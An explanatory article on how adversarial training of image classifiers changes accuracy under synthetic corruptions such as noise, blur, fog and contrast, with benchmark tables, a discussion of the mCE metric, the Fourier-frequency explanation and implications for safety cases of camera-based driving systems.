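# How adversarial training affects image models under natural corruptions and distribution shift, and what this means for safety claims

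## Adversarial training, image corruptions and operating conditions

Adversarial training teaches image-recognition models to give the same answer when a picture is altered in small, deliberately chosen ways. Computer scientists developed it in the 2010s as a defence against attackers, and it remains the most effective method of making models resistant to such changes, according to *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). As a side effect, a model trained this way also behaves differently on pictures that nobody has tampered with, and does better on some degraded images and worse on others. This matters to anyone who has to argue that a camera-based system is safe in stated conditions, because those conditions mostly concern weather, light and road type.

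### Adversarial examples

An image classifier, normally a neural network, labels an image by computing a score for every possible label from the image's pixel values. A digital colour image usually has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Standard training uses images that are unmodified except for ordinary augmentation such as random flips and crops.

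An adversarial example is an image altered slightly in a direction chosen to make a classifier fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, assigned to the photograph.

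Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by arguing that neural networks, though not linear, are linear enough for many tiny input changes to add up to a large change in the output. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε, and a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes it causes mostly cancel out.

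### Training as a min-max problem

One remedy is to train on such images with their correct labels. A fixed stock of them soon goes stale, though, since the images that fool a network change as its weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore generated fresh ones throughout training, and the error of one handwritten-digit classifier on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method down as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

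$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with label y from the training distribution, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed δ that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small. The perturbation radius ε limits the size of δ.

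Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random change δ within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, that is, how the loss would respond to a nudge in each of them.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
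4. If the total change now exceeds ε, pull it back to the limit (this is the projection), and keep every pixel value within its valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 scale and took seven steps of size 2. Suppose the random start has raised one pixel value by 3 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The first three steps take the change to 5, 7 and then 9, which the projection cuts to 8. The change stays at 8 for the remaining steps.

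The outer update is then ordinary training on the perturbed images with their original labels. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, adjusts them slightly and repeats the search on the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, a small step against the gradient at the true inner maximum reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

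The search takes a lot of compute because every step needs another pass through the network. A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves to the limit in a single step and only doubles the compute needed for training. At large ε, it can produce a network that withstands the one-step attack but nothing stronger. At small ε, it works about as well as PGD, which is why Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) used one-step methods for most of their models in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*.

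Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robustness, its accuracy on attacked images, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A robustness figure is therefore always specific to the attack used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that robustness measured by attack can fail under a stronger attack, while mathematical certificates are rigorous but often conservative.

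### What ε means for a pixel

Work on image models mostly uses one of two norms to measure the change that the radius limits. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The choice of norm also affects steps 3 and 4 of PGD. Under ℓ∞, step 3 adds or subtracts the same amount everywhere according to the sign of the gradient, and step 4 trims each value separately. Under ℓ2, step 3 follows the gradient itself, and step 4 shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

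Researchers usually rescale 8-bit pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which is why ℓ∞ radii appear as fractions of 255. With ε = 8/255, every value in the image can change at once by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range, so a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. With ε = 1/255, the same value stays between 127 and 129.

An ℓ2 radius instead limits the combined size of the changes to all values. Kireev and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, which allows a change of about 25 steps in one value or less than half a step in each of the image's 3,072 values. Radii in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are therefore not comparable. A change that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

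Common corruptions such as fog, blur and heavy noise change an image far more than any of these limits allow. Kireev and colleagues point out that, because this distance is so large in either norm, it is not obvious that training within a tiny radius should help.

### The corruption test sets

A common corruption is a synthetic degradation of an image, applied at graded severities. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C so that every laboratory could test on the same corruptions. ImageNet-C consists of 75 sets of images, made by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C is the corresponding benchmark for the small CIFAR-10 images.

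| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discreteness of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured glass, a camera in fast motion |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, local stretching, low resolution, compression |

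The fog is generated by the diamond-square algorithm, which makes a different random cloud for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, because a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some test results include these extras. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses 15 corruptions, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of the original list's Gaussian noise and frost, so two averages "over 15 corruptions" may not cover the same 15.

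Accuracy depends heavily on how severe the corruption is. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with standard training scored 96.3% on clean images, 96.1% on the lightest fog, 90.7% at the fourth severity and 74.3% at the fifth. Its average over the five severities was 90.0%, which is about 6 points below its accuracy on the lightest fog and 16 points above its accuracy on the heaviest.

There are two common ways to boil all this down to one number. Average corruption accuracy is the plain mean of the accuracies over all corruptions and severities. Mean corruption error (mCE) first compares the model with a baseline on each corruption. Write $e_{c,s}$ for the model's error on corruption c at severity s, and $b_{c,s}$ for the baseline's error on the same images. Dividing the model's total error over the five severities by the baseline's total gives a ratio $r_c$ for each corruption, and the mCE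 is the mean of the 15 ratios:

$$r_c=\frac{e_{c,1}+e_{c,2}+\dots+e_{c,5}}{b_{c,1}+b_{c,2}+\dots+b_{c,5}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_{15}}{15}$$

Papers usually multiply this by 100. Lower is better, and the baseline scores 100 by construction.

A model can improve on average accuracy while getting worse on mCE. For example, suppose a baseline has 5% error on brightness and 46% on glass blur, and a new model has 10% and 23%. Average accuracy rises from 74.5% to 83.5%, but the error ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the new model's mCE is 125, compared with 100 for the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's error gives heavy weight to corruptions that the baseline already handled well, which can include fog.

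The baseline also differs between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older and weaker network than ResNet-50, and remark that "any baseline will do". Yin and colleagues divide by the errors of their own model with standard training. A ResNet-50 with standard training has an mCE of 76.7 relative to AlexNet, but would score 100 relative to itself. Readers therefore need to know the baseline before they can use an mCE below 100 to judge the effect of adversarial training.

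Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error to measure how much error the corruption adds. The ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but mainly because it is more accurate overall.

### Attacked, corrupted and newly collected images

An attack test runs a search such as PGD against the finished model, so each model is tested on images made for it. The result is a worst-case figure for small changes. A corruption test uses the same images for every model, creates them without reference to any model, and averages the results over changes that are often large. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing image networks against corruptions, treats robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions as separate, each with its own attacks or test sets and its own remedies.

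Both tests alter pictures from the original test set, and the tester knows exactly what changed. The tester doesn't have this control with photographs newly collected from another place or source, because the camera, viewpoint, background and light may all differ at once. Such differences are natural distribution shifts, and neither ε nor a severity level describes them. A photograph taken in real fog also counts as a natural shift, however closely the synthetic fog in ImageNet-C resembles it. Kireev and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs. One study found that they need not, and another found that training which helped with synthetic blur also helped with natural blur.

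### Operating conditions and safety cases

Engineers who build automated vehicles state an operational design domain (ODD) for each system, which is the set of conditions in which they designed it to function, such as weather, time of day, geography and type of road. European type-approval rules use ODDs to limit the scope of automated driving, as Eriksson (2026) describes in *A Laboratory on the Road*. Manufacturers can build an ODD from the taxonomy of operating conditions that ISO (2023) has standardised, but each ODD is specific to one system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) stresses that it changes whenever the system's sensors or design change. A regulator might approve a camera-based perception component, a neural network that finds vehicles and pedestrians in video, for daytime driving in clear weather and light fog. The network, however,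 receives only pixel values, not a description such as "light fog". Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, therefore distinguish between the two levels, because people can describe an ODD in terms of weather and road users but cannot specify it down to the pixels.

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes this definition from an industry standard. Safety cases gained legal weight in June 2026, when a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which take a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). For the example component, one claim in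 the case would be that it detects pedestrians reliably enough in light fog, and the evidence might include test results on foggy images. Ryan and McDermid warn against relying on intuition for such evidence, because conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be equally hard for a network.

The same safety case may also have to address attacks. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead it, and they list adversarial training among the possible mitigations. If the manufacturer retrains the component this way, the camera and the wording of the ODD stay the same, but the earlier fog results come from the old network and don't show how the retrained one performs in fog.

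## Which corruptions get better and which get worse

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images have the same cause, so reducing one should help reduce the other. This was a good theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help with degraded images in general. The paper's tests supported this for noise, but fog and low contrast were large exceptions.

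### Why attacks and noise are related

Take a linear classifier, for which the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, many times over, and let μ be the fraction of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below one half, the ℓ2 distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

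where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies much farther out, at a distance of about 5.54. One mistake in a hundred on noisy images therefore implies an adversarial example more than twenty times closer than the noisy images themselves.

By the same formula, if training doubles the distance to the boundary, the error rate in the same noise drops from 1% to less than two in a million. This is how training within a tiny radius can help against noise that moves an image much farther than that radius. Real networks are not linear, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that Ford and colleagues examined came close to the formula. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors even farther from the image than its error rate in noise would predict.

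The formula applies to Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently, so we can't assume the same benefit for fog, which changes whole regions of an image together. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, with large gains on noise. But accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast. Training on random Gaussian noise instead lowered accuracy by a similar amount on fog and by even more on contrast, so the losses are not unique to adversarial training. Ford and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing a defence should test it on a broad set of corruptions, since tests with attacks or random noise would have missed these failures.

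Adversarial training usually improves accuracy on noisy images, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits scored only 78.2% under Gaussian noise, while a standard classifier scored 96.9%. This is probably because the digit images are almost purely black and white, so a network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. Rounding doesn't help once the noise is large enough to push pixels across the threshold.

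### The full CIFAR-10-C results

Yin and colleagues published a more complete comparison later the same year. The table gives their accuracies in percent, averaged over the five severities. The error ratio is the one used in the mCE, with the standard network as the baseline, so a value above 1 means adversarial training increased the error. The last column shows each network's accuracy divided by its own clean accuracy, with standard training first.

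| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Error ratio | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.3 | 87.3 | | |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 0.46 | 59.0 → 91.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 0.53 | 70.4 → 94.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 0.68 | 56.4 → 78.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 0.55 | 76.0 → 97.8 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.8 | 0.61 | 73.1 → 93.8 |
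| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 0.66 | 75.6 → 94.1 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 85.4 | 0.73 | 83.2 → 97.9 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | 0.88 | 83.6 → 94.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 1.02 | 83.9 → 92.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 1.07 | 87.8 → 95.8 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | 1.17 | 88.4 → 94.6 |
| Elastic | 86.0 | 81.8 | 1.30 | 89.3 → 93.7 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 1.30 | 85.4 → 88.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 2.55 | 98.6 → 99.8 |
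| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 2.73 | 93.5 → 83.2 |

Eight corruptions get better and seven get worse. The noises, pixelation, glass blur and Gaussian blur all improve by at least 9 points. Motion and defocus blur hardly change, so the claim that adversarial training helps with blur is too broad. Fog has the largest loss, at 17 points, followed by brightness at 8.

### Why the average improves while mCE worsens

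Average accuracy rises from 77.3% to 81.0%, yet mCE worsens from 100 to 108. Both figures come from the same 15 pairs of accuracies.

Eight corruptions improve by a total of 93.6 points and seven worsen by a total of 38.5, for an average gain of 3.7 points across all 15. The losses count for more when each change is measured as a ratio of error rates. The error on fog rises from 10.03% to 27.37%, a ratio of 2.73, while the error on shot noise falls from 32.27% to 17.25%, a ratio of 0.53. These changes are similar in points (17 and 15), but relative to no change, fog adds 1.73 to the sum of the ratios and shot noise subtracts only 0.47.

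The mCE gives extra weight to corruptions the baseline already handled well, and brightness is the clearest case. The standard network gets only 5% of those images wrong, so an 8-point loss on them raises the mCE almost three times as much as the 23-point gain on glass blur lowers it. Without fog and brightness, the mean of the other 13 ratios would be 0.84, and adversarial training would look like a clear improvement.

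If the adversarially trained network is the baseline instead, the standard network gets an mCE of 120, so each network scores worse than the other when the other is the baseline. The mCE can still be useful for ranking many models against a common baseline, but it can't be used to determine whether adversarial training helps overall. For a claim about fog, the fog row matters far more than either summary.

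### Separating fog from the general loss of accuracy

The adversarially trained network scores 9 points lower on clean images. Some of its losses on corrupted images only reflect this deficit, and the last column of the table roughly corrects for it.

The adversarially trained network keeps 99.8% of its clean accuracy when the brightness changes, slightly more than the standard network does. On this measure, snow, elastic distortion, motion blur and defocus blur also switch from losses to gains. Contrast improves too, from 85.4% to 88.3% of clean accuracy. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions on which the adversarially trained network keeps a smaller share than the standard network, 83.2% against 93.5%.

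The adjustment helps find the cause of a loss in accuracy, but it is a poor measure of performance. On images with altered brightness, the adversarially trained network still makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the standard one. A mistake is just as dangerous to someone crossing the road whether it comes from the changed light or from a network that was less accurate to begin with.

### Two very different figures for contrast

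In Yin and colleagues' table, accuracy under contrast corruption falls by 5 points. In the text, they accurately quote a 30-point fall, from 85.66% to 55.29%, reported by Ford and colleagues. The two losses were measured at different corruption severities and against different standard networks.

The larger loss is for the highest severity alone. Ford and colleagues broke down fog and contrast by severity, in percent accuracy:

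| Severity | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarial | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 94.2 | 84.6 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 93.7 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 92.5 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 85.7 | 55.3 |

At the lightest severity, the gap is about 8 points for both corruptions, roughly the same as on clean images. It widens with each increase in severity, reaching 32 points for fog and 30 for contrast. The damage specific to these corruptions therefore appears mostly at high severity.

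Severity does not explain the whole discrepancy, though. Averaged over all five levels, the loss on contrast in Ford and colleagues' figures is still 15 points, three times the loss in Yin and colleagues'. The adversarially trained networks score 77.0% in both papers, but the standard network scores 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' paper and 82.3% in Yin and colleagues'. Ford and colleagues' standard network does better on the hardest contrast images than Yin and colleagues' does on average over all five levels.

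Ford and colleagues took both of their CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues' public release. The standard network in that release reached 95.2% on clean images, while Yin and colleagues' reached 96.3%, so the two papers probably used different standard networks. Neither paper explains why the two networks differ by 10 points on contrast but agree to within half a point on fog. In *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, Guo and Ouyang (2020) measured a smaller standard network, a ResNet-20, at 93.5% on clean images and 85.1% on fog, but only 70.9% on contrast.

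Standard networks whose clean accuracies are within three points of each other range from 71% to 92% accuracy on contrast, and the adversarially trained network's 77% falls within that range. The adjustment for clean accuracy depends just as much on which standard network is the baseline. Ford and colleagues' standard network keeps about 97% of its clean accuracy on contrast, so against that baseline the adversarially trained network loses more on contrast, as on fog, than its lower clean accuracy explains. On CIFAR-10, the evidence that adversarial training does harm is solid for fog, but for contrast it depends on the baseline.

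### ImageNet-C

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for ordinary photographs. Ford and colleagues couldn't test adversarial training on ImageNet because nobody had released an ImageNet network that withstood strong attacks. Yin and colleagues tested training with random Gaussian noise instead. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 44.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on fog fell from 57.2% to 47.4% and on contrast from 44.5% to 35.8%.

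In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks: a ResNet-50 trained by Shafahi and colleagues, and a ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer, trained by Xie and colleagues. The accuracies below are again percentages averaged over five severities.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
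|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Frost | 38.1 | 25.6 | 43.9 | 40.4 |
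| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Elastic | 45.2 | 45.4 | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| JPEG | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Average | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

The losses on fog and contrast are much larger than on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognises about one foggy image in seventeen, while the standard one recognises almost half. On contrast, which was a borderline case on CIFAR-10, both networks lose more than 30 points.

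But the gains mostly disappear. Pixelation is the only corruption on which both networks clearly improve. Accuracy on Gaussian noise falls by 9 points for the ResNet-50 and stays flat for the ResNet-152, while accuracy on defocus blur falls by about half for both. Average accuracy drops by 10 points for each network, whereas it rose on CIFAR-10.

Lower clean accuracy explains part of this. Rusak and colleagues measured 75.2% accuracy on clean images for the standard ResNet-50 and 60.5% for the adversarially trained one. As a share of each model's clean accuracy, adversarial training modestly lowers accuracy under Gaussian noise, from 39% to 34%, and raises it under JPEG compression from 71% to 93%. The share falls from 61% to 10% under fog and from 52% to 13% under the contrast corruption, drops too large for lower clean accuracy to plausibly explain.

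The noise results need more caution because the published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and the compression changes the noise. Ford and colleagues tested a network that scored 57% on the heaviest Gaussian noise when they added the noise directly, but 10% on the compressed versions of the same images. Rusak and colleagues used the compressed ImageNet-C files, while CIFAR-10-C has no such compression, so some of the difference between the two benchmarks on noise may come from the file format.

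Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues had trained against universal perturbations, where the attacker has to find a single change that works on many images. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 11.4% to 20.1%, but fog fell from 18.1% to 4.3% and contrast from 14.7% to 4.8%. Average accuracy still rose from 21.1% to 22.2%, so a reader who saw only the average would miss the loss of three quarters of the accuracy on fog.

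Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported the opposite for a related method, adversarial logit pairing, which improved robustness to corruptions on a reduced version of ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues note that this method later turned out not to make networks harder to attack, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training that works. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) agrees with Rusak and colleagues on the contrast corruption, reporting that ImageNet models trained with PGD also lost accuracy on it.

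### Later results

Newer measurements mostly show the same split. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), adversarial training at ε = 8/255 raised a network's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 28.4% to 80.6%, but lowered it from 72.4% to 59.1% on fog and from 55.3% to 42.0% on contrast. Smaller radii did less harm. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results for three common forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C at the lowest severity. Even there, all three did worse on contrast than on fog or any of the noises and blurs. The paper doesn't include a standard network for comparison, so these figures can't show how much of the weakness comes from adversarial training.

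Choosing a different network design does not reliably solve the problem either. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared many adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10-C and found that they were no longer robust to fog and contrast at the highest severity. Architectures that resisted attacks better also tended to do better on fog, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 (1 would mean an identical ranking). For contrast the correlation was about −0.56, so architectures that resisted attacks better tended to do worse. The contrast result contradicts the paper's conclusion that searching for architectures with high adversarial robustness can give a guarantee under distribution shift.

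*From Snow to Rain* (2026) compared ways of training traffic-sign classifiers to handle snow and rain. At the highest severity, methods that used a model of the weather during training kept about 75% accuracy, while the baselines, including ordinary adversarial training, kept roughly 55–65%.

Other papers still report only averages, so it is hard to tell whether the losses have shrunk. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its version of adversarial training beat the next best by 0.57 points on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 19 corruptions. A method could achieve that average gain while losing ten points on fog if it gained a little over one point on each of the other 18 corruptions.

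## The frequency explanation and its limits

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and several blurs but reduced it in fog. Yin and colleagues proposed that the spatial frequency of each corruption explains the difference. On their account, adversarial training makes a model ignore fine detail and rely on smooth, large-scale content, so corruptions that mostly alter fine detail do less damage and those that alter large-scale content do more. This explanation fits many of the measurements but conflicts with one experiment in the original paper and several later ones.

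### Images as sums of waves

Any grid of pixel values equals a sum of wave patterns, each a set of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. Each wave has a frequency (how many stripes fit across the image), a direction, a strength and a position (where its stripes fall). The discrete Fourier transform computes all of these from the pixel values, and the inverse transform rebuilds the image from them without loss. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky darkening towards the top of the picture, while high frequencies carry fur, sharp edges and grain.

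Corruptions are classed as high- or low-frequency relative to photographs, which have most of their energy (squared strength) at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has the same average energy at every frequency, but it counts as high-frequency because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. Blurs also count as high-frequency because they remove or change fine detail. Fog is mostly low-frequency because it adds a smooth cloud. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel value towards the average by the same proportion, so the change is a faint negative of the picture and is also mostly low-frequency.

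Image models can use both low and high frequencies to classify pictures. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies, which made the pictures look like globs of color, and above 50% with only high frequencies, which people can barely see. A training method could therefore plausibly shift a model from one kind of information to the other.

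### Fourier heat maps

The main tool in the paper is the Fourier heat map, which records how often a model fails when a single wave covers the image. The procedure is:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j), which fixes the direction and spacing of the stripes.
2. Build the matching wave $U_{i,j}$, a real-valued pattern whose Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and its mirror point, and scale it to an ℓ2 length of 1.
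3. Add the wave to each color channel of a test image X, which gives $X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. Here v is a fixed length and r is a random sign, +1 or −1.
4. Measure the error rate over many images and color the cell (i, j) accordingly.
5. Repeat for every frequency, with the lowest ones at the center of the map.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used perturbations of length 4 on 1,000 test images. In one 32-by-32 channel, that length corresponds to a typical change of about 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, four times the limit that Mądry and colleagues set during training. The standard model often failed at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model withstood most higher frequencies, but the safe area at the center of its map was smaller, a loss that Yin and colleagues call "subtle but distinct". Training with Gaussian noise had much the same effect. The paper's ImageNet maps don't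 include an adversarially trained model.

A single wave also works as a crude attack. On ImageNet, some waves of length 24 cut accuracy to below 10%, though a person could still recognise the picture.

### Noise confined to a band

A heat map shows the effect of one wave at a time, whereas fog contains many at once. Yin and colleagues therefore generated Gaussian noise, kept only a square block of frequencies, and rescaled the result to an ℓ2 norm of 8. Without the rescaling, a narrow block would contain less noise than a wide one, and a model could look robust to it for that reason alone.

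When the noise filled only the 3-by-3 block of lowest frequencies, the standard model made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained model did far better. These results agree with the heat map, although the low-frequency block holds just 9 of the 1,024 frequency components of a CIFAR-10 channel.

### Filters in front of the model

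Both of these tests measure existing models. To change the frequency bias directly, Yin and colleagues trained models with a fixed filter applied to the input. A low-pass filter keeps a square of the lowest frequencies and deletes the rest, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. The table gives percent accuracy for each corruption, averaged over the five severities.

| | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
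|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

The low-pass models were trained without adversarial examples, yet they show the same trade-off, with gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter removes less than 1% of the frequency components, including the very lowest, and raises accuracy on fog by 7 points. This is good evidence that fog lowers accuracy through its effect on low frequencies. Similarly, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that deleting low frequencies from foggy images raised accuracy by up to 40% on tasks that depend on texture.

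A low-pass filter still doesn't closely reproduce the effects of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered accuracy by 13 points on contrast and 8 on fog, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 5 on contrast and 17 on fog. If both methods did harm only by making the model depend on low frequencies, the larger drop should occur on the same corruption for both.

### The high-frequency share of a corruption

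To compare all 15 corruptions at once, Yin and colleagues reduced each one to a single number. If X is a clean image and C(X) its corrupted version, then C(X) − X is the change that the corruption makes. Let H be a high-pass filter that keeps the 27-by-27 square of highest frequencies on the 32-by-32 grid. The share of the change's energy at high frequencies is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

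averaged over all test images and severities. Pure Gaussian noise would score about 0.71, because it spreads its energy evenly and the filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 components. A smooth veil would score close to 0.

They then plotted this share against the change in accuracy relative to the standard model and fitted a line for each training method. With adversarial training, Gaussian noise training and the low-pass filter, accuracy gains tended to be larger on corruptions with a larger high-frequency share.

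The plot is weaker evidence than the filter experiment because some of its slope could come from how much room the standard model leaves for improvement, regardless of frequency. That model does worst on noise and glass blur, which also have large high-frequency shares, and it leaves almost no room for improvement on brightness.

### Training on noise that matches fog

If frequency content decides which corruptions a model can handle, then training on noise with the same frequency content as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by training a model on CIFAR-10 images with added "fog noise". To make the noise, they measured how strongly the benchmark fog changes each wave in an image, then added up all the waves, giving each an independent random strength whose typical size matched fog's effect on that wave.

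The model's heat map showed better robustness to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the benchmark's fog corruption fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest.

Yin and colleagues base their explanation on an asymmetry in natural images, which hold most of their information at low frequencies. A model can therefore ignore high frequencies but not low ones. Accuracy does fall much faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones. A model trained with high-frequency noise can learn to ignore the whole affected band, but one trained with low-frequency noise still has to use the band that the noise disturbs.

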